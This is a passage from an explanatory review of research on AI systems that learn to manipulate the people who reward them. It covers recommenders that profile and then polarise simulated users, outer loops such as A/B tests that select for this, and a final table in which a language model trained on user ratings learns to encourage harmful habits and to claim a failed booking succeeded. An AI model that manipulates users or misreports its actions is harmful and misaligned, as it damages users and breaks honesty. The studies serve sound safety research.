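Kasirzadeh and Evans built their simulator to find out whether a learner would polarise users if doing so increased clicks, whereas most of the simulators in the previous comparisons were built to measure how well recommenders perform. Their simulation has five kinds of user, including the partisan user, and the table gives each kind's initial probability of clicking on an item from each source.

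| Simulated user | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left (the partisan user) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In each training session, the tabular Q-learner made 30 recommendations to one of the five kinds of user, picked at random. After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the policy for 10,000 sessions with each kind of user and recorded how often it chose each source at each step.

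### Profile, polarise, satisfy

For about the first quarter of the session, the policy showed the two left-leaning users mostly centrist and left-wing items, and their clicks indicated which kind of user it was serving. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing items, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing items, which these users were now more likely to click. With right-leaning users it did the reverse.

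The recommender profiles users before polarising them because a sequence that polarises a left-leaning user loses clicks with a right-leaning one. Before the first recommendation, the chance that a user leans left is 40%. It rises to 64% if the user clicks on a left-wing item, and to 81% if they click on a second one. A few test recommendations are therefore enough to make polarising worth the risk of losing clicks.

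Some of the probes also polarise users. Every record starts empty, so a fixed policy has to begin with the same item for everyone. If that item is left-wing, it tests a left-leaning user but already pushes a right-leaning one further right.

Centrists were the exception, and the policy mostly gave them what they already liked. In this simulation, opposing items affect only users who lean left or right, so a recommender gains nothing by trying to polarise a centrist. Centrists are a partial control because the same learner, after the same training, did not sacrifice short-term reward on users it couldn't influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report a full control, which would retrain the learner with the influence switched off. Even so, without that influence it is hard to explain why the policy shows a long run of right-wing items to users it has already identified as left-leaning.

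The strategy also worked on four new kinds of user. Two were more extreme than the training users and clicked on their own side's items with probability 0.5. The other two leaned left or right but rarely clicked on centrist items. All four reacted to opposing items by the same rule as the training users, so the test doesn't show whether the strategy would work on people who respond to influence differently.

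Kasirzadeh and Evans also retrained the learner several times, and it reached nearly the same policy each time, so tampering was a repeatable result in this environment.

The paper does not give the number of training sessions or the average value of the polarisation factor p, both of which are needed to judge how easy the discovery was. To detect the gain from a right-wing opening followed by left-wing items, a learner needs about 155 sessions with each opening at p = 1.1, but about 49,000 at p = 1.03. The learned policy suggests that p was nearer 1.1, because its opening lasts a quarter of a session, which is seven or eight items, and seven is the best number for the partisan user at p = 1.1.

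The ceiling on click probabilities is also uncertain. The main text sets it at 0.75, to stop users from clicking on everything from their own side, but the formal appendix sets it at 1.0. With the higher ceiling, the best strategy at p = 1.1 would get 21 clicks instead of 17.95.

### The baseline that earned nearly as much

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a simple rule that picks sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then always shows the source with the highest click rate in the session so far. The rule earned about as much reward as the learned policy. They conclude that policies without tampering can earn similar rewards, which they say makes the learner's consistent preference for tampering more worrying.

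This reading is too generous to the baseline. Its ten random recommendations include 3.3 right-wing items on average. At p = 1.1, these raise the partisan user's probability of clicking a left-wing item from 0.40 to about 0.55. If the rule then always picks the left-wing source, it gets about 13.3 clicks in total. The same rule would get 10 if recommendations did not influence the user, so about a quarter of its clicks come from polarisation it caused by accident.

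A simplified version of the learned policy shows four left-wing and four centrist items, then seven right-wing items, then 15 left-wing ones. At p = 1.1 it earns about 13.95 clicks, close to the baseline. A policy that profiles the user in the same way but then shows only left-wing items earns 10.8, so deliberate polarisation gains about three clicks. The comparison with the baseline doesn't show this gain because the baseline polarises too.

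Q-learning compares actions available from the same record, not its own total with another recommender's, so the similar totals also don't mean that the learner had a weak signal. Once the learner has profiled the user, polarising and then satisfying them earns 11.95 further clicks, compared with 8.8 for showing left-wing items throughout.

### A deep learner with attractors built in

A deep learner might or might not do the same. In their 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues trained a model of preference change on logs and also trained recommenders with PPO.

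In their simulator, a user's tastes and the available items are represented as directions on a circle. A session has ten steps. At each step the recommender chooses one of six slates, each a mixture of items centred on a different direction, and the user has to pick an item from it. The engagement is the cosine of the angle between that item and the user's current tastes, so it is 1 when they match perfectly, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The maximum total engagement for a session is therefore 10.

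Users start with tastes near 130°. They expect future slates to resemble the current one, and their tastes tend to shift in ways that would make such slates more enjoyable. A recommender can therefore shift users' tastes in a particular direction by repeatedly showing them items from that direction.

It has a reason to do so because Carroll and colleagues made users' choices more consistent in two regions, around 80° and especially around 270°. A consistent user more often picks the items that match their tastes best, so engagement is higher there. This builds in Russell's premise that predictable users are more profitable. (Russell is one of the study's authors.)

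The table shows results averaged over 1,000 simulated sessions. The last column scores the same choices against users' initial tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement | Engagement judged by initial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, trained on the simulated users | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon, trained on the simulated users | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, trained in a model learned from logs | 6.40 | −1.24 |

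The long-horizon recommender concentrated users' tastes in a single region. A score of −0.08 over ten steps means that the items users picked were, on average, roughly perpendicular to their original tastes.

The myopic recommender used the same training set-up with a discount factor of 0 instead of 0.99, so the difference of 1.78 in engagement is a fair estimate of what counting later rewards added. The myopic recommender also pushed users towards the same region, though less strongly, so some of the change under the long-horizon recommender would have happened without any planning. With random slates, users' tastes drifted the other way.

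In the third row, Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on a model they had fitted to logged sessions rather than on the simulated users themselves, then tested it on those users. It still earned more reward than the myopic recommender and moved users even further from their initial tastes. A learner can therefore find a tampering strategy without first trying it on users.

These logs were unusually varied. Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 sessions and trained the model on 7,500 of them. In half the sessions, the recommender chose its slates at random from a large set. In the rest, it chose a random slate 20% of the time and otherwise showed all kinds of content equally.

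Even with such logs, the model's estimates were far off for some policies. It estimated the engagement of the policy trained on the simulated users at 5.58, when the true figure was 7.49. Its estimate for the policy trained inside the model was much closer, at 6.49 against a true 6.40. A company that relied on these estimates would have chosen the policy with the lower true engagement.

Carroll and colleagues also made the hidden state much less of an obstacle. Besides the current slate and the user's last choice, they gave the learner estimates of the user's past and present tastes, calculated using the simulator's true rules. They did this to speed up training. It makes the best policy easier to find, although they note that it doesn't change which policy is best. Each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop.

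They acknowledge that they designed the experiment "such that an RL system would act on its incentives to manipulate preferences". The experiment therefore shows that PPO can learn to shift tastes over several steps, but not how often PPO would do so in environments not chosen for that purpose.

### Paying for clicks and paying for extremity

Sparr (2022) tried a deep Q-network with several rewards in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by Kasirzadeh and Evans. In Sparr's simulator, each user's political belief is a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and the recommender chooses among seven categories of content, from far left to far right. Content pulls a user's belief toward it if the two are close and pushes the belief away if they are far apart, and this influence grows as the user clicks more. A session lasts up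 to 500 recommendations, but users who get too many items they don't want may leave.

The learner's only input was its last 100 recommendations and whether the user clicked on each one. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' recommender, it received no estimate of the user's hidden state. Sparr trained three versions. One earned a point for every click, one only for clicks on far-left or far-right items, and one only for clicks on centrist, lean-left or lean-right items. All three lost a point if the user left. Sparr compared them with random recommendations and with a handwritten rule that tried categories for 25 steps and then showed the most-clicked one.

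| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Handwritten rule | 61% | 20% |
| Deep Q-network, paid for all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Deep Q-network, paid for extreme clicks | 59% | 18% |
| Deep Q-network, paid for moderate clicks | 51% | 23% |

The version rewarded for all clicks came close to a null result. It learned to profile users and serve them accordingly, and it changed their beliefs little on average. It kept more users than the handwritten rule, but its click rate was no higher. Users' beliefs clustered in a few narrow bands, but the handwritten rule produced similar bands without learning anything about influence.

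The simulator's design explains most of this. The probability of a click depends on the distance between the user's belief and the item, not on the belief itself. Since the recommender has content for every part of the spectrum, it can serve a moderate about as well as an extremist, and it gains little by turning one into the other. Sparr likewise attributes the small shift to the lack of an incentive. Because the simulator offered hardly any reward for tampering, the result does not show that a deep Q-network would miss a tampering strategy with a larger reward.

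When Sparr rewarded the learner only for extreme clicks, it moved most users to one end of the spectrum or the other. It first showed slightly left- or right-leaning users content that suited them, which increased their engagement and made later content influence them more strongly. Then it moved on to more extreme items. It also showed some far-left content to right-leaning users, apparently using the repulsion to push them further right. It was least successful with users in the centre, about half of whom quit.

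Rewarding the learner for moderate clicks produced a large shift towards the centre, but worked less well on users who began at the extremes. Sparr suggests that depolarising was harder because the learner could use only attraction, while the polarising version could also use repulsion.

These runs are better evidence about hidden state and function approximation than either of the earlier studies, because a neural network learned to influence users over multiple steps from only a record of recommendations and clicks. But the reward made this much easier to discover than it would be for an ordinary recommender. A centrist who clicks on centrist items earns the learner one point per click under the usual reward and nothing under the polarising one. The learner therefore gave up almost no reward by moving such a user away from the centre, although it risked losing the user altogether.

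The experiment also took a lot of data. Sparr trained each of the two manipulative versions for a million sessions, or up to 500 million recommendations. Sessions must have been short early in training, since users who saw random content had all left by the 80th recommendation. The learner therefore had to become reasonably good at retaining users before its training data could show the effects of influencing them over many recommendations.

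### Rankers that copy a strategy from their data

In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tested several recommenders that, like most, are not reinforcement learners. They trained the models on logged clicks and then let them interact with simulated users. Before the interaction, they recorded which items each user would like best if shown alone. They consider a recommender manipulative if it gets more clicks while a smaller share of those clicks goes to the user's initial favourites.

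Two of their four experiments concern the order of items within a single list. One uses the decoy effect, in which an option looks better beside a similar but worse one. A model that considers the whole list learned to exploit such effects more readily than one that scores each item separately, provided the training data contained enough examples. This influences the user's choice but does not depend on a lasting change in the user, so it is not tampering in the sense relevant here.

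The third experiment is closer to tampering. Users have limited time, and better documents use up less of it, so a recommender can get more total clicks by steering users towards topics with better documents. Zhu and colleagues wrote two recommenders by hand. One always follows the user's initial tastes. The other, the planner, knows each topic's average quality and looks ahead. The planner gets fewer clicks than the other in the first nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards, the same pattern of early loss and later gain as in tampering.

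They then trained two click predictors on equal amounts of data from each recommender. Only one predictor used the user's clicks in the current session. The table compares both recommenders and both predictors. A preference shift of 0 means a user's ranking of favourites is unchanged, and 1 means it is entirely different.

| Recommender | Click rate | Clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
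|---|---|---|---|
| Follows initial tastes | 36.3% | 67% | 0.002 |
| Click predictor without recent clicks | 37.3% | 53% | 0.007 |
| Click predictor with recent clicks | 38.3% | 32% | 0.014 |
| Planner | 38.6% | 28% | 0.020 |

The predictor with recent clicks came close to the planner on every measure, although it was trained only to predict clicks. Neither predictor beat the planner. Both seem to have copied a long-horizon strategy that another system had put into the data, rather than discovered one. A myopic learner can therefore continue a strategy after the system that introduced it is gone.

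This strategy may not count as manipulation, since it leads people to better documents. But as with the astronomy videos, that doesn't affect how hard the strategy is to learn.

For the fourth experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a model of real users fitted to logs from a game company. One recommender, trained with PPO directly on this model, did learn by trial and error. It raised the click rate to 55.2%, from 43.8% for a recommender that followed users' initial tastes. The share of clicks on initial favourites fell from nearly 100% to 57%, and the preference shift rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

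PPO's reward, however, was the number of clicks on the list it had just put together. This gave it no incentive to prepare users for later lists, so the extra shift in their preferences is better classed as incidental drift. Most of the shift also occurred under the recommender that followed users' initial tastes.

Zhu and colleagues then trained four click predictors on PPO's data alone. These reached click rates of 45% to 49%, and the ones that used recent clicks behaved more like PPO than the ones that did not. When most of the data came from the recommender that followed initial tastes, the pattern reversed, and the predictors without recent clicks shifted preferences more. Whether using recent clicks made a predictor more manipulative therefore depended on how the earlier recommender had behaved.

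### What the designs made easy

The table below shows the experiments in which a recommendation could affect later clicks, except the game-company experiment, where PPO was rewarded for one list at a time.

| Experiment | Learner | Choices per step | Steps per session | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Tabular Q-learning | 3 | 30 | Learned to tamper, except with centrists |
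| Carroll and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 10 | Learned to tamper with a long horizon |
| Sparr, all clicks | Deep Q-network | 7 | Up to 500 | Little shift in beliefs |
| Sparr, extreme or moderate clicks | Deep Q-network | 7 | Up to 500 | Learned to move users as paid |
| Zhu and colleagues, time budgets | Click predictors | 10 | Up to 20 | Partly copied the planner |

A learner with few choices can explore them quickly. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a random recommendation opposes a partisan user's views one time in three. The simulations also sort content in advance by the property that influences users, whether political leaning or direction of taste. A learner on a real platform would have to discover which of millions of items affect users in the same way.

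In all three simulators where a learner discovered how to influence users, the influence took effect quickly and built up gradually. For example, users in Carroll and colleagues' simulator could abandon their original tastes within ten choices. None of the three simulators required a long run of similar items before users began to change, so a learner could build up the strategy step by step.

Friends, news events, rival platforms and other outside influences also did not change the simulated users' tastes during a session, and the users all followed the same basic rule in responding to recommendations. This removes most of the noise that would make small effects hard to detect.

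The large number of simulated sessions is a less serious objection, because half a billion recommendations is not many for a major platform. But a platform could not start with random recommendations and lose every user by the 80th recommendation, as Sparr's random recommender did.

The simulations differ most in how much reward a learner could gain by changing users, and the outcomes closely match this difference. Learners tampered in the simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans, Carroll and colleagues, and Sparr, where some kinds of user were much more rewarding than others. The only reinforcement learner rewarded for every click in a simulation where all users were about equally easy to serve did little to change their beliefs.

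But a strong incentive was not always enough. In the simulators built to measure performance, some deep learners missed a larger long-term reward. Published studies may also over-represent successful tampering, since researchers who want to demonstrate a danger have little reason to publish a simulation in which the learner didn't tamper.

The most informative next step would be to take a simulation in which the learner tampered and make it gradually harder until the learner no longer does. Sparr proposes adding noise and making belief shifts smaller to find when manipulation becomes infeasible. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest more sources, longer sessions, users whose tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and a deep Q-network instead of a table. Each change would need matching runs with the recommender's influence on users switched off.

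## Selection by an outer loop: population training, tuning and A/B tests

Most of the learners that tampered in these simulations counted later rewards. A myopic learner ignores them, but the process that chooses among myopic learners may count them. Suppose a company tries two myopic click predictors on partisan users. One shows left-wing items throughout, and the other has a variety rule that happens to open each session with seven right-wing items. With a polarisation factor of 1.1, the first gets 12 clicks per session and the second gets 17.95. If the company keeps whichever predictor gets more clicks per session, it will keep the second, which polarises its users.

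An *outer loop* is any process, automated or human, that selects among learners or their settings by measured results. The *inner loop* is the training of each learner. Setting the inner loop's discount factor to zero doesn't make the whole system myopic, because the outer loop can still select for behaviour that improves results at any point in the period it measures.

### Population-based training

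Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, an automated outer loop. It trains many learners in parallel and pauses after a fixed number of steps, called the *interval*, to do the following:

1. Measure the performance of every learner.
2. Replace the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their weights and their settings, such as the learning rate.
3. Change every learner's settings slightly at random, leaving the weights alone.
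4. Resume training until the next interval ends.

Many tuning methods choose only the settings. Population-based training also copies weights many times in one run, so it can select for behaviour that no setting controls.

In the first experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing zero for both minimizes the expected loss at that step. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step, so it can be predicted perfectly. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the first number's whole variance from the next one, so it lowers the total over the two steps whenever that variance exceeds 0.25. Gradient descent on the current error doesn't account for this later gain and pulls the guess back to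 zero.

The second experiment used the prisoner's dilemma in which Q-learning with a discount factor of zero sometimes cooperated. The learner plays against its own previous action, and the table gives the reward at each step.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

The learner's policy is a single number, the probability q of cooperating. If q is fixed, the average reward is (q − 1)/2, which is highest when the learner always cooperates. The inner loop, REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, optimises only the immediate reward, which is half a point higher for defecting, so it pushes q down. An outer loop that compares learners' average rewards after they have played for a while selects for a higher q.

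Plain learners passed both tests, almost never giving up current performance for later gains. Learners under population-based training often failed, especially when the population was large and the intervals between rounds of copying were short. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by chance, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

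Population-based training also produced cooperation with an interval of one step, even though the outer loop then seems to have no longer horizon than the learners. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five cooperating learners, each earning 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −0.5. Once both have defected twice, both earn −0.5 and the remaining cooperators still earn 0, so selection turns against defection. Selection can favor cooperation in this way because a learner's current policy is evidence of how it acted at the previous step, and that action affects the reward the outer loop uses to compare learners.

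### How a myopic Q-learner can cooperate without an outer loop

The same correlation explains why the Q-learner cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop. It kept a running average of the reward for each action and took the action with the higher average, except for the 10% of the time when it chose at random. If its previous action had been equally likely to be cooperation or defection, whichever action it took now, the averages would have been −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and it would have defected.

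In the runs that failed the test, both averages instead stayed around −0.07. A learner that mostly cooperates earns about 0 for cooperating and 0.5 for an occasional defection, so its estimate for defecting rises until it switches. Its first defection then earns 0.5, but the next ones earn −0.5 and lower the estimate, so it returns to cooperating. This cycle led it to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

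This route is fragile. It worked only when the learner started with a memory of one bad result from defecting and with its previous action set to cooperation. Recording its previous action would also have kept the learner from cooperating, because it would then have compared the two choices within each row of the table, where defecting always does better. A recommender's record never captures the user's state completely, so some correlation of this kind could remain, but we can't tell from the experiment how large it would be.

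### The toy news recommender and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. That user type then becomes more interested in the top article, and its loyalty to the service rises or falls in proportion to its interest in that article. The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict clicks.

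The experiment comprised 20 trials of population-based training, each with 20 learners and an interval of 10 steps, and 20 trials without it from the same random seeds. The outer loop only copied learners and did not adjust their settings. It selected for accuracy, which a learner can raise by predicting users better or by making them easier to predict. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

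Faster learning might explain faster drift, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. Users in the simulation would change under any recommender, so the result concerns the additional drift. Copying may also have contributed, because a network that had specialised in one group of users would keep showing what they liked after being copied to another population. A control in which articles had no influence on users would help separate this effect from that of the incentive.

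The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, a competitor. This reduced non-myopic behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners in both tests, although populations of ten with an interval of one still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also kept every Q-learner from settling into cooperation.

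In the news recommender, context swapping had no significant effect on drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when population-based training wasn't used. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable there because the user populations grow apart, so the best recommendations for one population are wrong for another.

### Learners that shape other learners

Games between learning programs offer a stronger demonstration, because the thing being changed is itself a learner. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. A *naive learner* improves its policy as if the other player's policy were fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that two naive learners usually end up defecting.

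Their method, LOLA, adds the other player's next update to the objective. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies and V₁ and V₂ the players' expected returns, a naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA adjusts it to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂

The gradient is with respect to θ₂, and η is the opponent's step size. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA player can choose its policy partly for how it will affect the opponent's update. Two LOLA players learned tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move, and so they cooperated.

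LOLA accounts for only the opponent's next update and requires knowledge of how the opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits with an outer loop called M-FOS. M-FOS treats each game as one step, lets the opponent update after each game, and trains the shaping player on its total return over 100 such updates. The outer loop can use any general-purpose optimiser. The table shows average scores against a naive learner.

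| Player | Own score | Naive opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS, trained with a genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 |

M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its naive opponent had learned to cooperate, and then exploited that cooperation. The opponent ended up with less than it would have got from constant mutual defection. The version of M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm most resembles a company choosing between products. It used no gradients and kept whichever variants scored best, yet it found a strategy that naive learners miss, investing early and exploiting later.

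Later work simplified the method. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes a concurrent version in which the shaping player is a single agent without memory that updates only after a whole series of games. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), a method called Advantage Alignment works with more than two players. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models in games where mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round. Two naive learners scored 1.00 each. When one player updated only after five games and its opponent updated after every game, the slower-updating player scored 3.96 and the opponent 0.10. The slower-updating player also saw a summary of earlier play, but giving a naive learner a similar summary did not produce this advantage.

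A separate outer loop isn't always necessary. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained a player to adapt to its opponent within a single 100-round game, then froze its weights. A second player, trained by reinforcement learning against the first, learned to extort it. Because the first player adapted within the game, the second player's ordinary returns already included the benefit of shaping it. Similarly, a recommender's ordinary returns include the benefit of shaping its users when they change within a session. An outer loop matters when users change too slowly for the learner's horizon to capture.

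People are harder to shape than these simulated opponents, which followed a known kind of update rule. The outer loop could also start again with thousands of fresh opponents, whereas a platform has one population of users and cannot reset it.

### A company's launch cycle as a search

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. It keeps the better version, engineers modify it, and the cycle repeats. This resembles population-based training, except that the company launches the better version instead of copying it, and the changes come from engineers' ideas instead of random adjustments to settings. The cycle could therefore select for influence on users even if every model is a myopic click predictor and nobody at the company intends the influence.

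For that to happen, tests must last long enough for changed users to affect the results. Suppose each of the partisan user's 30 recommendations takes a day. After a week, the variant that opens with seven right-wing items has 0.7 clicks and the honest one has 2.8, so a company running a one-week test would reject the tampering variant. The totals are equal on day 13, and after 30 days tampering leads by 17.95 to 12. The result also depends on the metric. A company that compared only the latest day's clicks would prefer the tampering variant from day eight.

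The variants must also differ in how they influence users. Two click predictors trained on the same logs may recommend nearly the same items. But *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post about chatbots, points out that in complex software an update meant to change one behaviour is likely to change others. Launch decisions then select among these unintended side effects. For recommenders, such differences could come from variety rules, exploration rates or the weights on different kinds of engagement. Selection can find a strategy only if some setting produces it. In a readership split evenly between left and right, a setting that shows more right-wing items would fail, while one that opens with items from the side the user dislikes could succeed.

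Finally, the company needs enough rounds of testing. At a polarisation factor of 1.1, adding one right-wing item at a time improves the total at every step up to seven, so the company could build the whole strategy in seven successive tests, or 21 months at three months per test. If influence begins only at the seventh item, each of the first six additions loses clicks and the company rejects it. A redesign that introduces all seven at once could still win a test. Engineers can try such large changes, which gives a launch cycle an advantage here over a learner that explores one item at a time.

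The number of users is a smaller obstacle. The first added item gains 0.86 clicks, which a test could detect with about 155 partisan users in each group. Tests are also plentiful. According to Collis's slides on *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, platforms such as Facebook run thousands every day. But if a company assigns users to new groups for each short test, the people changed by one variant are spread across all the variants in the next test, and every variant benefits equally from the change. Reassignment therefore works like context swapping, and it may work better than context swapping did in the toy recommender, because random groups from one large population stay comparable.

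### Tests that measured changes in users

Google has run tests that meet the first requirement. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured whether people learn to ignore search ads. One of their methods was to show both groups identical ads after the test, so that any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had seen before. They could not rely on watching the gap between the groups grow during the test, because seasons and other product changes moved it by more than the learning did.

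Their other method tracked the change during the test. One group saw the new version every day. A second group also saw it, but its members changed each day and came from a pool that almost always saw the old version. Each day, both groups saw the same ads and differed only in what they had seen before. Across ten changes to ad ranking and the number of ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level along roughly exponential curves.

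The tests usually took about three months each, so the team had very few data points. It used them to build a model that predicts long-term changes from short-term measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove these changes. Google then used the predictions as a criterion for judging new tests. It had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

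This is a documented outer loop that gave up immediate clicks to get users who would click more later. A tampering strategy has the same structure, though Google increased later clicks by showing people fewer and better ads. The case is weaker evidence that ordinary testing finds such strategies unaided. Hohnhold and colleagues say that short-term tests might well have supported showing more ads. Google found the long-term effect because its staff suspected it and designed experiments to measure it. Those experiments measured averages over whole groups, from which a recommender could not learn how to influence a particular person.

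Other cases show how much a short test can miss. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, notes that worse search results make people search more at first but later drive them away. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, in which listening time was three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have suggested. In both examples, people eventually used the service less, so longer tests would have led these companies away from a harmful change.

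Since 2013, Facebook has kept a group of users almost free of ads, and it assigns them to the group when they open an account. The group made up 0.5% of users in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that surveyed users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those in the almost ad-free group. Because the two groups never saw the same version of the site, this comparison cannot separate a lasting change in users from the immediate effect of ads, which lead people away from the site. Facebook keeps the group to check that its systems work as expected, rather than to choose between recommenders.

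Such long comparisons remain difficult because, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) note in *Measuring Long-Term Treatment Effects*, an effect may take months or years to accumulate while the product keeps changing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls for platforms to exempt some users from changes to recommenders for 12 months or more, and to publish the aggregated results. Those results could reveal harm to users. But if a company also used them to decide which version to launch, and judged them by engagement, its outer loop would select for long-term effects on engagement that short tests miss.

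### Automated launch cycles

Language-model agents now run parts of this cycle, which increases the number of variants and rounds. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes agents that propose changes to the deep reinforcement learning model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. A fast loop screens the proposals offline, by prediction error or by correlation with key signals, and a slow loop tests those that pass on real users against the company's main business metrics. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of human launches from the previous six months on the metric for YouTube as a whole, and 73% on the metric for the page.

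Automation doesn't necessarily make slow strategies easier to find, because if a variant would lose clicks at first, the fast loop could discard it before any user sees it. Live trials also remain expensive and noisy. *RecHarness* (2026), which surveys several such systems, notes that for this reason, letting a language model choose freely what to try leads to low success rates.

*CORAL*, by Azhar and colleagues at Meta, describes an agent that repeatedly adjusts a live recommender and keeps a memory of its past decisions and their outcomes. They tested it on two large social platforms. In principle, the agent could connect a rise in engagement with a change it made several cycles earlier, which a series of separate short tests cannot do.

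## Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot companies can also train language models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like a recommender rewarded for clicks, a model trained this way can get more reward by influencing the people who supply it. The language model is much more likely to discover how. A recommender that shows right-wing items 1% of the time opens with seven in a row only once in 10¹⁴ sessions. But a pretrained language model has learned from enormous amounts of human flattery, salesmanship and deceit, and some of its replies already contain them, so training only has to make those replies more common.

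### How selection amplifies a rare reply

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how fast this happens. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. Let z be 1 if a reply has some trait, such as flattery, and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the weight that training gives the reply. Selection then changes the average of z by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

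where w̄ is the average weight. (The full equation adds a term for imperfect copying.) The trait spreads if it merely correlates with reward. In one demonstration, reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and a trait became more common when it correlated with that quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) introduce a framework with a similar purpose, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

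Suppose training keeps the top-rated 1/16 of conversations as examples to imitate. A tactic that appears in 1% of conversations and always ranks in that top group then makes up 16% of the examples. A tactic that raises ratings only slightly spreads more slowly. The table assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution and that, after each round, the model uses each tactic as often as it appeared in the examples.

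| How much the tactic raises a conversation's rating | Growth in the first round | Rounds to go from 1 in 1,000 conversations to half |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to beat every other conversation | 16-fold | 3 |
| 1 standard deviation | 4.7-fold | 5 |
| 0.32 standard deviations | 1.8-fold | 12 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1.2-fold | 36 |

The third row corresponds to opening a partisan user's session with one right-wing item at p = 1.1, which gains 0.86 clicks against a standard deviation of about 2.7. Flattery that pleases the user immediately is closer to the first two rows. In every case, training cannot amplify a tactic that the model never produces.

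### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such training would make a well-behaved model manipulative. (Micah Carroll also led the work on simulated recommenders that learned to shift tastes.) They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeated the following steps:

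1. Let the model talk to thousands of simulated users.
2. Have a second language model play each user and rate the replies from 1 to 10.
3. Label the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down.
4. Update the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same prompt.

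The conversations came from four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling, smoking and hotel reservations. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 different openings for these conversations.

| Setting | Sub-environments | Length in steps | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 12 | 1 | Wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
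| Booking-assistance | 4 | 2 | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action-advice | 8 | 2 | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | To nudge the user into doing it |
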